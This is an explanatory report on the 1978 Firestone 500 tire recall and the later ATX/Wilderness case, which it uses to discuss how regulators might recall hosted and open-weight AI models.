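# The Firestone 500 Tire Recall as a Precedent for Recalling AI Models

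## What a product recall is, and what would be recalled when the product is an AI model

A product recall is a notice to the people who own or use a product that it has a defect, together with a remedy from the maker. Companies recall food, toys, medicines and cars. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects in vehicles and tires, and it can order a recall if the maker refuses to hold one. Regulators have begun to use the same word for artificial intelligence. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said in September 2026 that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The practical steps for recalling a model are much less settled than those for recalling a tire.

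The Firestone 500 was a steel-belted radial tire that the Firestone Tire and Rubber Company began making in the early 1970s. Its tread tended to separate from the rest of the tire. According to *Firestone 500 Steel Belted Radials*, by the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer advocacy group, Firestone replaced or partly refunded under warranty 17.5 percent of the 500s it made between January 1971 and March 1978, compared with 5.5 percent of its other radials. In July 1978 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) announced a provisional finding that the tire had a safety defect, according to press releases collected in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Announces New Markings for Motor Vehicle Controls* (1978). The releases also report that Firestone agreed in October to recall some 10 million tires, of which about 7.5 million were still in service. By then NHTSA had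 information on 41 deaths and 65 injuries that allegedly resulted from the failures.

Warranty returns, consumer complaints and a leaked NHTSA survey of car owners did most to expose the Firestone 500's defects. People often misremember the part insurers played; insurance claims are known for helping to expose a second Firestone case, in 1998–2000, over tires fitted mainly to the Ford Explorer. The 1978 recall was a settlement, though it is often remembered as a government order. NHTSA threatened an order that July, but Firestone settled before the agency issued one, "after months of angry negotiations", in the words of Time's *Firestone rolls them back*. Anyone who looks to 1978 for a model of AI oversight should therefore look first at complaints and the maker's own files, and should expect bargaining over the recall.

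### How a steel-belted radial comes apart

Both Firestone cases centered on tread separation, in which the tread and the outer steel belt come away from the rest of the tire. NHTSA's *Engineering Analysis Report and Initial Decision Regarding EA00-023* (2001) describes this failure in detail for Firestone's later Wilderness AT tires. The 500 was an older design and had its own problems, chiefly in getting rubber to stick to brass-coated wire, but it had the same basic construction.

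A radial tire has an inner liner that holds the air. The carcass surrounds the liner and is a ply of cords that run straight across the tire from one rim edge to the other, hence the name "radial". Two belts of steel cord, each coated in a thin layer of rubber, wrap around the carcass, and the tread sits on top of them. At both shoulders, where the tread meets the sidewall, a thin strip of rubber called the belt wedge holds the belts slightly further apart, which reduces the strain on the rubber at their edges.

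The edge of the steel belt is the tire's weak point. Rubber bonds poorly to bare steel, so makers plate the cords with brass, but the cut ends of the cords at the edge have no plating, and the bond there is the poorest in the tire. The strain is also highest at the edge, because stiff steel abruptly meets soft rubber there and the edge flexes every time the wheel turns.

Separation begins when rubber loosens around one cord end. It spreads to neighboring ends, back along the cords and around the circumference, until the small gaps join into a crack between the two belts. The crack grows by a constant amount per revolution until it is about 10 to 15 millimeters long. After that, it grows faster because each increase in length releases more energy. Meanwhile, oxygen from the air inside the tire seeps through the carcass and ages the rubber. Finally, the outer belt and the tread tear off, most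 readily at high speed, when centrifugal force is greatest. The driver can lose control even if the tire stays inflated, particularly if it is a rear tire.

A driver may get some warning that a tire is separating. CLM, an association for people who handle insurance claims and litigation, describes a bulge at the shoulder and, in truck tires, a thumping noise or a vibration in the steering wheel. But the damage is mostly hidden. In the tires that NHTSA examined, separations generally came only after several years of driving, so a maker could sell millions of tires before anyone could learn much from the first failures. Not every radial separates. Of the comparison tires from other makers that had lost at least 30 percent of their tread, 44 percent showed no separation. NHTSA worked from the principle that a tire should wear out before it breaks, and it is hard to think of an equally simple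 principle for a chatbot.

### Five steps from injury to remedy

The route from the first failed tires to a recall has five steps, and the 500 went through nearly all of them.

1. People leave injury records. These include warranty returns, complaints, insurance claims and lawsuits. By July 1978 NHTSA had analyzed more than 6,000 consumer reports about the 500, which alleged more than 14,000 tire failures.
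2. Someone finds a statistical signal in the records, meaning a count of failures high enough above the expected number to justify an investigation. NHTSA compared Firestone's adjustments with those of five other large makers and found that the 500's rate was at least double that of any other tire line.
3. The regulator or the maker finds a defect. This is a legal judgment, and a signal alone does not settle it. NHTSA first makes an initial decision (in 1978 it said "initial determination"), hears the company and the public, and may then make a final one.
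4. The regulator compels the maker to act, or makes it plain that it will. To win an order NHTSA has to prove that the defect exists.
5. The maker provides a remedy. Firestone replaced the recalled tires, free of charge, with its newer 721 radial.

A case can skip a step or stall at one. In August 2000, Firestone decided that its ATX tires and some of its Wilderness tires were defective and recalled 14.4 million of them. NHTSA had opened an investigation three months earlier but had not ordered a recall. A year later, NHTSA was concerned about Wilderness tires made after a 1998 design change, but it judged the evidence too weak to find a defect because few of those tires had been on the road long enough to fail. The steps also depend on different institutions, so a government could have every power it needs to recall an AI model but lack the records it needs to decide when to use them.

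### Recall, withdrawal and repair

In everyday speech, a company "recalls" a product whenever it takes it off sale. In law, the term is narrower: a recall reaches the copies that people already have, and its remedies can include repair, replacement and refund. Stopping further supply is a withdrawal, which need not affect those copies. For example, a shop that clears its shelves of a dangerous heater has withdrawn it, but the heaters already in people's bedrooms stay there.

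For tires, a withdrawal from sale would have achieved much less than a recall. Even if Firestone had pulled every unsold 500 from its dealers, millions would have stayed on the road. Firestone didn't withdraw the unsold tires either. While NHTSA was opening its defect investigation, the company was selling off its remaining stock at half price in some southern states, according to the Center for Auto Safety.

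A free repair or replacement is not a recall if the maker admits no defect. In May 2001 Ford offered to replace all Wilderness AT tires on its vehicles at no charge. NHTSA continued its investigation, partly because the offer left out vehicles from other makers, and partly because owners are more likely to respond when told that their tires have a safety defect than when a company merely offers new ones. If a regulator accepts a fix without a defect notice, fewer owners are likely to respond.

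For AI, the line between recall and withdrawal depends on where the software runs. Apple removed the chatbot app Talkie from its App Store in November 2026 after reports that its characters had sent sexually inappropriate messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). The app had 11 million monthly users. Removing an app from a store is a withdrawal because it ends new downloads but does not in itself delete the app from phones that already have it.

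Five months earlier, the American developer Anthropic suspended access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with a US national security order, according to The Star's *Anthropic cuts access to AI models over US 'national security' order* (2026). The order followed a disputed jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safety restrictions, and the shutdown came three days after launch. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, adds that Anthropic called the action disproportionate. Because the models ran on servers under the company's control, suspending access ended both new supply and existing use. The European Union's AI Act defines recalling an AI system to include disabling its use as well as returning it to the company that provides it. Still, switching a model off is only part of a recall in the NHTSA sense, which also requires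 that users be told what was wrong and given a remedy.

### What a deployed AI model consists of

Unlike a tire, which is one object from one factory, a chatbot is a system of components that several parties may have built. The company that develops a model and puts it on the market is its provider. A business that uses the model in its own product or service is a deployer, and sometimes one company is both.

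The core of an AI product is the model's weights, billions of numbers set during training. Software uses the weights to calculate, from the text so far, a probability for each possible next word fragment. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The pick usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. The model receives standing instructions along with the user's message, for example to act as a bank's help desk and decline medical questions. Separate filters check the input and output. The rest of the product may store past conversations, let the model search the web or run programs, and verify the user's age.

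Control over these parts shifts when the provider publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then download and run the model. Such a model is called open-weight. A hosted model instead stays on servers the provider controls, and users reach it over the internet.

| Part | What it does | Who controls it in a hosted model | Who controls it in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the text so far into a choice of next words | Provider | Anyone who holds a copy |
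| Instructions | Set the model's role and limits before the user writes | Provider, often with additions by the deployer | Whoever runs the copy |
| Filters | Block or replace some requests and replies | Provider, and the deployer if it adds its own | Whoever runs the copy, who can also leave them out |
| Surrounding product | Supplies memory, tools, age checks and the screen the user sees | Deployer | Deployer, or the user at home |

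"Recall the model" can mean several things. A provider might retire the weights, rewrite an instruction, tighten a filter or return users to an earlier model version, which is one fixed combination of weights, instructions and filters. If the provider hosts the model, it can do any of these centrally. Once other people have downloaded the weights, it can stop offering the download and warn them, but it cannot change or delete the copies they already have. In this respect, open-weight copies are more like tires than hosted models are, and in one way they are harder to recall than tires, because each copy can be used to make more.

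The tire trade also had something like deployers. Firestone made the same tire for other companies to sell under their own brands. Montgomery Ward sold it as the Grappler, and Shell sold it as the Super Shell. The 1978 agreement made Firestone responsible for recalling these brands too. Like a driver with Grapplers, someone who uses an airline's chatbot may not know which company made the underlying model.

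Much also depends on what the AI is part of. If a model steers a car, it is a component of a motor vehicle, and the law that covered the Firestone 500 covers the car and its software. If it reads scans in a medical device, the device regulator has authority over it. In these settings the product has a stated purpose, an agency with expertise in the field, and a recall system that predates the AI. A general-purpose model, which can draft a letter or discuss a drug dose, has no single purpose to measure it against. The law has tended to reach such models through other categories. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the European Union added OpenAI's chatbot to a list of digital services subject to stricter safety rules. That treats ChatGPT as an online service rather than as a product with a defect. Companion bots, which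 play the part of a friend or partner, fall between single-purpose products and general-purpose models because they have a recognizable use and group at risk. Bernstein (2026), in *From bans to recalls*, treats them as a public health matter, with particular concern for children.

### Where a model differs from a tire

The most obvious difference is that AI failures are diffuse, and recognizing them looks like a bigger obstacle than their rarity. A driver whose tire loses its tread knows that something has failed, and the torn tire remains as evidence, so even rare failures could be counted. NHTSA could rank plants and compare brands in its 2001 analysis even though the worst group, ATX tires from Firestone's plant in Decatur, Illinois, had only about 550 tread separation claims per million tires. A chatbot may give bad advice that someone acts on weeks later, or write code with an error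 that surfaces in another company's software. The person harmed may never connect the harm to the chatbot, and has no failed part to take back to a dealer.

A model also changes after sale, whereas a Firestone 500 stayed as the factory had made it, apart from wear. The last three digits of the identification number on the tire's sidewall gave its week and year of manufacture (385 meant the 38th week of 1975), so NHTSA could set the limits of the recall by the dates on which Firestone had improved the construction. A provider can alter a hosted model overnight without changing its name. By the time a complaint arrives, the combination of weights, instructions and filters that produced the harmful reply may no longer be running.

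Harm can also be hard to trace to one component, even with tires. Ford and Firestone fought over whether the tire or the Explorer was to blame for the later crashes, and the evidence was mixed. NHTSA noted that the Explorer carried heavier loads than Ford's Ranger pickup and that Ford recommended a lower tire pressure for it. The agency declined to settle the dispute, but it knew which tires had come apart and could still find them defective. US vehicle law allows a defect finding based on a product's record of failures, without proof of the engineering cause. A chatbot's dangerous advice is harder to trace, because the weights, the deployer's instructions, a filter that missed the reply and the user's wording may all have contributed, and the text looks the same whichever was at fault.

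## How the Firestone 500 defect was found and the recall obtained, 1972–1980

Firestone's staff wrote about the 500's weakness in 1972, but NHTSA did not open its defect investigation until February 1978. The company agreed to a recall that October. Much of the delay came about because Firestone had test results, complaints from its largest customers and a count of the tires returned under warranty, while almost everyone else saw one failed tire, or one crash, at a time.

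### Inside the company

Firestone rushed into making radial tires under pressure from Goodyear and Michelin. According to the Center for Auto Safety, it began production in late 1971 and early 1972, almost two years before it had fully developed and installed modern machinery for them. In the meantime, it modified equipment meant for bias-belted tires, an older design in which the cords cross the tire at an angle. Knowledge at Wharton's *Firestone's Second Big Tire Blowout*, which draws on a 1983 Harvard Business School case study, reports that this saved time and money but caused a great deal of trouble.

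In 1972 a Firestone quality control manager warned in writing of an "adhesion problem" and described a test tire in which "the rubber peeled cleanly from the wire". People at Firestone apparently thought they had solved it, until another executive wrote late that year that Chevrolet might stop buying the tires because of belt separations. In September 1973 Thomas Robertson, the director of development, told top management in a memo that the company was making "an inferior quality radial tire" that would separate at the belt edge at high mileage. Time's *But Firestone continued to sell a troubled tire* reports that Firestone made and sold nearly 24 million 500s over the next five years, at about $50 each. That figure is probably too high for the period after the memo, since the Center for Auto Safety counts 23.5 million for all production from January 1971 to March 1978.

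Firestone's large customers, including dealers, General Motors, Shell and the tire and accessory firm Atlas, also complained about the quality of the tires. Buyers of this size could see a pattern that a single motorist could not, but they took their complaints to Firestone. The company responded by changing the tire while continuing to sell it. One change was a new rubber coating for the steel cords, made with resorcinol, a chemical that helps rubber bond to metal. Improving a product during production is normal, and it would have counted in Firestone's favor if it had worked. But the complaints continued, and the new coating did nothing for the tires that people had already bought.

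The adjustment records were the broadest evidence. By the Center's count, Firestone adjusted 4.1 million of the 23.5 million 500s. An owner who returned a blistered tire for a discount on a new one learned only about that tire, but Firestone could count all the returns and damage claims. John Moss, the California congressman who led a House investigation of the 500 in 1978, concluded that the company had "early knowledge of the serious failure propensities of the 500". He cited the high adjustment rates of the first years, Firestone's unusual speed in settling damage claims, and its efforts to improve on the early tires.

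A 1975 internal Firestone report also recorded that some steel-belted radials the company had made for General Motors vehicles had failed a government high-speed test. The public learned of this on July 23, 1978, when the Akron Beacon Journal, Firestone's hometown newspaper, published a story about the report.

The memos are weaker evidence than the adjustment figures. Investigators and journalists quote the most damaging pages they can find, and engineers in any large company criticize its products. Robertson's memo alone would show only that one senior person expected trouble. The adjustment figures came from dealers all over the country and do not depend on which passages someone chose to quote.

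### What outsiders could see

In June 1974 a Firestone 500 blew out on the Neal family's car near Las Vegas. The crash killed both parents and crippled one of their children. The five surviving children sued, alleging that the tire was defective, and Firestone eventually settled out of court for $1.4 million, as Time's *Congress looks at radial tires* reports. Such a settlement compensates the family but ends the case before a court can rule on whether the tire was defective.

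That fall the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement agency, began receiving unconfirmed reports that a steel-belted radial had failed in a fatal police crash. The Center for Auto Safety identifies the victim as an Alabama state policeman driving on Firestone 500s. The Bureau's law enforcement laboratory collected accident reports from Alabama and Florida, test reports from the California Highway Patrol, and surveys by associations of police chiefs and fleet administrators. It also obtained federal data on tire failures, sorted by type of construction.

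The National Bureau of Standards' *Report on an Investigation of the High Speed Hazards*, published in 1977, lists at least two police deaths and one permanent disability from steel-belted radials that failed at high speed. One state highway patrol had reported more than 200 other failures. The Bureau concluded that general-use tires of any construction were unsuited to high speeds, and recommended that police on high-speed patrol use only models their makers had approved for that use. This was sensible advice for police departments, but it made the failures look to everyone else like a hazard of police driving. Sorting tires by construction does not distinguish Firestone's radials from Goodyear's, and the Center notes that the Bureau did not single out the 500 for special criticism.

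NHTSA had also been investigating Firestone, at first over a different tire, a bias-ply model also sold under the 500 name. According to Manos's 1976 opinion in *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Coleman*, the agency provisionally determined in May 1975 that this tire did not comply with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 109, which sets high-speed and endurance tests that a tire must pass on a laboratory wheel. Modern Tire Dealer's *The spirit of '76* records that Firestone used a temporary restraining order in October 1976 to resist a recall of tires that had passed the tests but in which NHTSA officials had found cord separations. According to the Center for Auto Safety, the agency dropped that investigation, opened another into whether the radial 500 met the standard, and then quietly dropped that one too.

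These were compliance cases, which concern whether a tire meets a fixed test, while defect cases concern whether it fails too often in use. A tire that separates after years of driving can pass a laboratory test when new, so NHTSA was using the wrong kind of case to address the failure Robertson had predicted.

Meanwhile, Firestone recalled some of its radials in small lots. In November 1976 it recalled more than 5,000 Steel Radial 500s because it feared the rubber was "undervulcanized", or not cured enough, which it said could lead to tread separation. In 1977 it recalled 400,000 tires made in 1973 and 1974 that fell short of the high-speed requirement. Knowledge at Wharton describes this recall as voluntary but the result of government "arm twisting", and adds that Firestone had found about 25,000 defective tires from its plant in Decatur, Illinois. The two recalls covered less than 2 percent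 of the 500s. Anyone who read about these recalls could reasonably have concluded that Firestone had made a few bad batches and dealt with them.

### The owner survey and its accidental release

In November 1977 the Center for Auto Safety, relying on consumer complaints, urged Firestone to recall the 500. The next month NHTSA announced a survey of 100,000 car owners who had radial tires. Satisfied owners rarely write to a regulator, so NHTSA could not tell from complaints how many tires were working well. By surveying owners of radials in general, it could compare the share of Firestone's customers who had trouble with the share among other companies' customers.

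The Center gives the number of owners surveyed but not how many replied, which limits how far readers can rely on the results. Owners whose tires had burst had more reason to reply than those whose tires had not, so the survey may well have overstated how often radials failed. But this bias would raise the rates for all brands, so a comparison between brands would still be valid unless Firestone's customers were especially keen to reply. Some may have been, because the Center had called for a recall the month before.

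Firestone learned that the results were unfavorable and sued in federal court in Cleveland to stop NHTSA from releasing them. During that dispute, the agency opened its defect investigation. It had more than 500 consumer reports of blowouts, tread separations and out-of-round tires, which alleged ten accidents and two injuries. NHTSA opened other investigations in early 1978 with far fewer complaints. Its list of investigations, published by the U.S. Department of Transportation, includes one into wheel bearings on 1975 General Motors cars that began with 11 complaints, and one into a power steering hose on American Motors cars that began with 55 complaints and more than 27 alleged fires. There were many more Firestone tires than American Motors cars, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but 500 reports was still a lot by the agency's standards.

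The survey results became public through an apparent mistake by NHTSA staff, though people often call it a leak. The Center had asked for documents about the 500 under the Freedom of Information Act, and the staff included an internal memo describing the results. The Center released the memo on March 30, 1978.

On May 8 New West magazine published "Hell on Wheels", an investigation by Moira Johnston. Later that month Moss's subcommittee began hearings, at which Johnston testified. The number of consumer reports at NHTSA rose from about 500 in February to more than 6,000 in July. The tires could hardly have become twelve times worse in five months, so most of the increase must have come from owners who had learned from the publicity that other people had the same problem and that someone was collecting reports. Those reports could still be true, but the increase is poor evidence of how fast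 the tires were failing.

### NHTSA's July finding and its disputed numbers

On July 9, 1978, NHTSA announced its initial determination that the 500 and identical tires sold under other names had a safety defect. The agency had received more than 2,200 reports directly, alleging more than 7,300 failures, and further reports through consumer groups and members of Congress. In all, the reports alleged more than 14,000 tire failures, 29 deaths, more than 50 injuries and hundreds of accidents with property damage. Firestone estimated that about 15 million of the tires were still in use. NHTSA expected them to keep failing and called on the company to recall them immediately.

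The death toll differs between accounts mainly because it grew. When NHTSA opened the case in February, its reports included two injuries and no deaths. The count was 29 deaths in July and 41 deaths and 65 injuries by October 20, the totals that most later accounts repeat. Some of the twelve deaths added in those fifteen weeks may have come from older crashes that relatives and lawyers had only just reported. NHTSA said only that the deaths "allegedly" resulted from tire failures. Later writers have often dropped that word, but the agency did not publish a finding that the tire had caused each of the 41 deaths.

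The adjustment totals are harder to reconcile. In July NHTSA put the number of adjusted 500s at more than 1.5 million, "based on production figures provided by Firestone". The Center for Auto Safety later gave 4.1 million, and neither explains the difference. The lower number probably covers only some years or some part of production. If Firestone had adjusted only 1.5 million of 23.5 million tires, the rate would have been about 6.4 percent, barely above the 5.5 percent that the Center gives for the company's other radials. But NHTSA said in its July announcement that the 500's rate was at least double that of any other tire line.

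The 1.5 million figure also dates from a time when Firestone was refusing to answer many of NHTSA's questions. In December 1978 NHTSA released internal Firestone documents, which the Center then analyzed. The 4.1 million figure is better for the tire's whole run, and 1.5 million is best read as a minimum based on incomplete data. How much an adjustment rate can prove about a defect is a separate statistical question.

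### How NHTSA put pressure on Firestone

The July determination did not require Firestone to do anything, because NHTSA could order a recall only after a public hearing and a final determination.

NHTSA had also sent Firestone a special order, a formal demand that a company answer written questions and hand over documents. Firestone refused to answer many of the questions about its steel-belted radials, so the government had to ask a federal court in Washington to compel the answers. When NHTSA made its initial determination, it was still trying to get evidence that Firestone already had.

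On August 8, according to Knowledge at Wharton, Firestone argued at the NHTSA hearing that the 500 was safe. The next day the company indicated that it was willing to resolve the dispute. On August 15 Judge Flannery issued the court's opinion on the special order in *United States v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co.* (1978). The House subcommittee published its report on August 16.

Moss found in that report that Firestone had long been able to prevent deaths that it knew its tires could cause, and had allowed them "in the exercise of clear and conscious choice". He did not speak for every member, since the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *The safety of Firestone 500 steel belted radial tires* (1978) includes additional and dissenting views. The report had no legal force over Firestone, but the company now faced a public accusation from Congress, a regulator threatening to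 order a recall, and a growing number of lawsuits from individuals and groups of owners.

NHTSA had its own reasons to settle. Firestone had shown that it would go to court over a survey, a set of questions and an earlier recall, and it would surely have contested an order covering millions of tires. Federal law required manufacturers to provide a free remedy only for tires bought within roughly the last three years, so a longer dispute would have left fewer owners entitled to one.

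### What the settlement covered

Secretary of Transportation Brock Adams announced an agreement in principle on October 20. Firestone estimated the recall might cost as much as $230 million. Adams said the government had wanted to be certain that the recall was necessary and that the company could meet its responsibilities to its customers. The two sides took another five weeks to settle the details and signed the final agreement on November 29. By then, owners were filing many complaints with NHTSA about getting their tires replaced.

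The recall's scope depended on when a tire was made, when its first owner bought it, and whether its tread had five or seven ribs, the raised bands that run around the tire. A third group, the TPC tires, went on new General Motors cars.

| Tires | What owners received |
|---|---|
| Five-rib 500s sold from September 1, 1975, and made before January 1, 1977 | Free replacement |
| Seven-rib 500s and TPC tires sold from September 1, 1975, and made before May 1, 1976 | Free replacement |
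| 500s and TPC tires sold before September 1, 1975, about 6 million | Notice of the defect finding and a new tire at half price |
| 500s and related tires made after the cutoff dates, about 5 million | Nothing until 1980 |

The three-year limit set the starting date. NHTSA urged Firestone to recall the older tires as well, but the law required the company only to notify their owners, and Firestone would not go beyond its half-price offer. The result was perverse because the older tires had had the most time to deteriorate and included those from the early years whose adjustment rates Moss had singled out.

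NHTSA set the end dates at the points after which its investigators judged that the tires had improved. The agency compared Firestone's adjustment rates over the years with those of other makers. It also looked at changes in construction, the plants involved and how failure patterns differed by tire size, then checked all of this against individual complaints.

Sources give different totals for the recall. In October the Transportation Department put it at about 10 million tires, of which about 7.5 million were still in service. The Center for Auto Safety puts the November recall at 14.5 million, while Invention & Technology's *Getting It Wrong* gives an eventual total of 8.7 million. The 14.5 million may include tires eligible for half-price replacement, since those 6 million and the 7.5 million due for free replacement add up to 13.5 million, but no source confirms this. The 7.5 million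 tires thought to be in use are the most important figure for judging the danger on the road.

Finding the owners was difficult. Dealers and makers were supposed to keep purchase records for three years, but NHTSA doubted that the records were complete or accurate. Firestone could write to nearly all owners whose tires had come with a new car, but it generally had no record of who owned replacement tires. NHTSA and Firestone therefore agreed to treat any 500 made from March 1, 1975, as having been sold after September 1, unless it was on a 1975 model car, so in most cases the tire itself served as proof of when it was sold.

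To reach people who would not get a letter, Firestone agreed to place large advertisements in the Sunday editions of 242 newspapers and to send a news release to 3,800 more. It also agreed to show a 30-second television message, presented by its chairman, Richard Riley, or another spokesman, at least once on two major networks. NHTSA had the right to review the advertisements and the letters.

Owners had 60 days from receiving their letter to take it to a dealer, but replacement tires were in short supply. Firestone promised to make more than 400,000 tires a month for the recall. At 400,000 a month, replacing 7.5 million tires would have taken about a year and a half. Outside the agreement, the company also offered refunds to people who had paid toward replacing a failed tire since September 1975.

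Firestone admitted nothing. Riley said the company had agreed to the recall because publicity had "implanted" the thought of a defect so strongly that customers needed reassurance. But Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA from 1977 to 1981, told Time in 1978 that Firestone had known for some time that the tires were "a severe problem". She also thanked the thousands of consumers who had written and called, and described the agreement as the best available for most consumers within the limits of the law. She discussed Firestone again in her *Statement of Joan Claybrook on Firestone Tire Defect and Ford Explorer Rollovers* (2000), given to a Senate subcommittee during the second case.

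### The petition, the fine and the second recall

The settlement gave owners of newer 500s nothing, on the theory that Firestone had fixed the tire. The Center for Auto Safety checked that theory against the internal documents that NHTSA had released and the complaints still coming in. It found no difference between the recalled tires and the later ones, which had the same tread separations, broken belts and blowouts. On September 26, 1979, it petitioned NHTSA to have the later tires recalled too.

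On May 12, 1980, NHTSA fined Firestone $500,000 for selling the 400,000 tires recalled in 1977 while knowing that they did not meet the high-speed requirement. The fine came to $1.25 per tire. Under the 1978 settlement, the agency had given up the right to fine Firestone over the larger recall, which covered millions of tires. The fine was trivial compared with the $230 million that Firestone expected to spend on replacements, so any deterrent had to come from the cost of the recall, the lawsuits and the damage to the brand.

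Firestone announced on July 16, 1980, that it would recall the 5 million tires made after the earlier cutoff dates. The Center attributes this largely to a complete change in the company's top management that spring. The second recall suggests that NHTSA set the cutoff dates too early in 1978, although a decision by new managers is weaker evidence of this than a finding about the tires would have been. Owners of these later tires waited more than a year and a half longer for a recall. Lawsuits over the failures were still going in 1982, when Haight ruled in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* on three groups of plaintiffs who wanted to sue Firestone as a class.

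### Firestone's defense

Firestone's main defense was to blame its customers. According to Invention & Technology, executives attributed the failures to poor maintenance and bad driving habits. The argument had a real basis, because many motorists neglect their tires, and an underinflated tire flexes more and runs hotter, which strains the belt edges. Claybrook also took tire pressure seriously. A week after the October agreement, she wrote to urge the major oil companies to keep air free at service stations, because some had begun charging 25 cents for four minutes of it.

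But motorists also underinflated Goodyears and Firestone's other radials, and customers returned those tires far less often. Misuse could explain the gap only if buyers of the 500 treated their tires much worse than other people did, and there is no sign that Firestone showed this.

The company's own documents also suggest that the fault lay in the tire rather than in customers' neglect. The rubber that peeled from the wire in 1972 was on a test tire that no customer had used. The high-speed test that some of the tires failed is run on a laboratory wheel at a set pressure. Robertson's memo attributed the problem to the tire rather than the driver. Firestone also kept changing the tire's construction, which suggests it did not think the problem was just customers forgetting to check their tire pressure.

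A broader defense was that steel-belted radials had made driving safer overall. *An Engineering Safety Analysis of the Steel Belted Radial Tire* (McCarthy, 1980) considered the risks of the recalled 500 alongside the safety benefits of such tires. The argument is fair for radials as a class, and it gives regulators a good reason not to frighten people away from them. But it is a weak defense of the 500, because the alternative for most buyers was another company's radial.

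The defense is strongest for individual crashes. A high failure rate shows that a tire line is worse than its rivals, but not why a particular tire came apart. Some of the 41 people may have died in cars with badly underinflated tires, or in crashes that a sound tire would not have prevented. NHTSA could seek a recall of the whole line without settling those questions, but a family suing over one death would have had to address them.

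## How insurance claims pointed to a second Firestone defect, and the reporting law that followed

Firestone's second tread separation crisis produced far fewer complaints than the first but more deaths. It centered on the ATX, which Firestone began making in 1990 for the new Ford Explorer, and on the later Wilderness AT. At a hearing in September 2000, Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, compared 14,000 alleged failures and 41 deaths for the 500 with 1,400 complaints and 88 deaths for the newer tires (House Committee on Commerce, 2001). He attributed the difference to the vehicle, because a sport utility vehicle is more likely than a car to go out of control and roll over when a tire fails. A regulator that waited for as many complaints as there had been in 1978 would have acted too late, but insurers hear about serious crashes because they have to pay for them.

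### State Farm's 21 reports

State Farm was the largest auto insurer in the United States and covered about one car in five. Samuel Boyden, a research administrator at its Illinois headquarters, gave the fullest account of its warning in sworn testimony at the House hearing. When State Farm's claims staff saw something unusual, they could phone headquarters to ask whether there was already a recall or investigation. They had a financial reason to ask, because an insurer that has paid a customer can try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss (called subrogation), and a known defect strengthens its case.

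Boyden's office received one call about tread separation on a Firestone ATX in June 1998 and three more in July. He searched earlier records and found others. On July 22, 1998, he spoke to NHTSA and followed up with an email about 21 reports, 14 of them involving Explorers from 1991 to 1995. Two of the cases were fatal. He had not noticed such a trend with any other tire.

In the summer of 1999, he phoned NHTSA with ten more reports from 1998. On December 2, when the agency called him about several other subjects, he mentioned about 35 more. On April 25, 2000, at NHTSA's request, he sent a breakdown of 70 reports going back to 1996.

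Accounts of the warning give figures of 21, 66 and 70, which are running totals from July 1998, December 1999 and April 2000. None is a full count of State Farm's claims, because staff chose which cases to phone in. Even 21 was a lot for one insurer. If State Farm's customers were typical, there would have been about 100 similar cases nationwide.

Accounts differ on whether State Farm also warned Firestone. On August 16, 2000, the Los Angeles Times quoted a State Farm spokesman as saying that the insurer had been complaining to Firestone since 1997. Insurance Journal reports that a second spokesman denied this the same day and said State Farm had only sought reimbursement for individual customers. Firestone also denied receiving any formal report. Boyden's testimony supports these denials. He said that he had no contact at Firestone and that local claims staff had probably dealt with the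 company through subrogation. State Farm's lawyer knew of at least six such claims. Firestone therefore received reimbursement claims for particular tires, but there is no good evidence that anyone at State Farm told it about the trend.

### Why NHTSA did not act until May 2000

Boyden got no response to his email, which House investigators later found in an NHTSA file. Rodney Slater, the Secretary of Transportation, said that the claims were few and, incorrectly, that they had involved no deaths. Sue Bailey, who had recently taken over NHTSA, also thought the numbers were low. On its website, the Roberts Law Firm quotes her as saying that the agency received 500 tire complaints a year, but that only about 46 in ten years concerned ATX and Wilderness tires. Ditlow replied that NHTSA had often opened investigations on one or two complaints, particularly when someone had died.

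The form of the warning probably mattered as much as the numbers. State Farm removed names and vehicle identification numbers to protect its customers' privacy, and Boyden didn't believe NHTSA had entered the cases in its public complaint database. An engineer who wanted more detail had to ask for it, and nobody did before 2000. Boyden also exchanged information with the agency on about 150 investigations and evaluations a year, so the ATX was one of many subjects they discussed.

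Members of Congress disagreed about whether a lack of money was to blame. Edward Markey said NHTSA's budget had fallen by a third since 1980. Billy Tauzin, who chaired the hearing, replied that funding for the agency's defect investigation program had risen by half.

A television report prompted the investigation. In February 2000 the Houston station KHOU broadcast a story about the tires, and viewers began phoning NHTSA to report their own cases. The agency opened its investigation on May 2, more than 21 months after Boyden's email. As in 1978, publicity brought in complaints that owners had not thought to make. State Farm found the trend early, but its warning did not start the process that led to the recall.

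### Who else had evidence

Firestone had the most evidence. Tauzin said that injury and damage claims over the tires rose from 16 in 1992 to 37 in 1995, 150 in 1996, 294 in 1997, 384 in 1998 and 772 in 1999. (The printed transcript runs some of these figures together, but this reading fits his total of about 1,800, which includes 172 claims from 2000.) More than 1,400 of the claims involved Explorers. NHTSA did not ask for the claims data before 2000, and Firestone did not volunteer it.

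Firestone told House staff that tire makers did not use injury claims to look for defects because there were too few of them. It said it had first analyzed its claims for trends in the summer of 2000, when NHTSA asked for the data. John Dingell, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed this. Staff had found Firestone analyses of its 1998 claims that already pointed to ATX tires and to the plant in Decatur, Illinois. Dingell also linked that plant to many of the company's problems in 1978. Goodyear said it routinely checked its own claims for failure trends. Public Citizen, a consumer group, testified that Firestone's documents recorded a large jump in tread separation claims in 1997 and 1998, which someone at the company had probably noticed.

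Ford learned of tire failures abroad. In 1998 a Ford dealer in Saudi Arabia wrote that he had first reported the problem in mid-1997, and asked, "Do we have to have a fatality before any action is taken". According to a March 1999 memo, Firestone's lawyers had "major reservations" about a plan to notify Saudi customers, partly because they thought the US Department of Transportation would have to be told. Ford replaced tires in Saudi Arabia at its own expense, and later in Venezuela, without informing NHTSA. Jacques Nasser, Ford's chief executive, testified that no law required the company to inform the agency.

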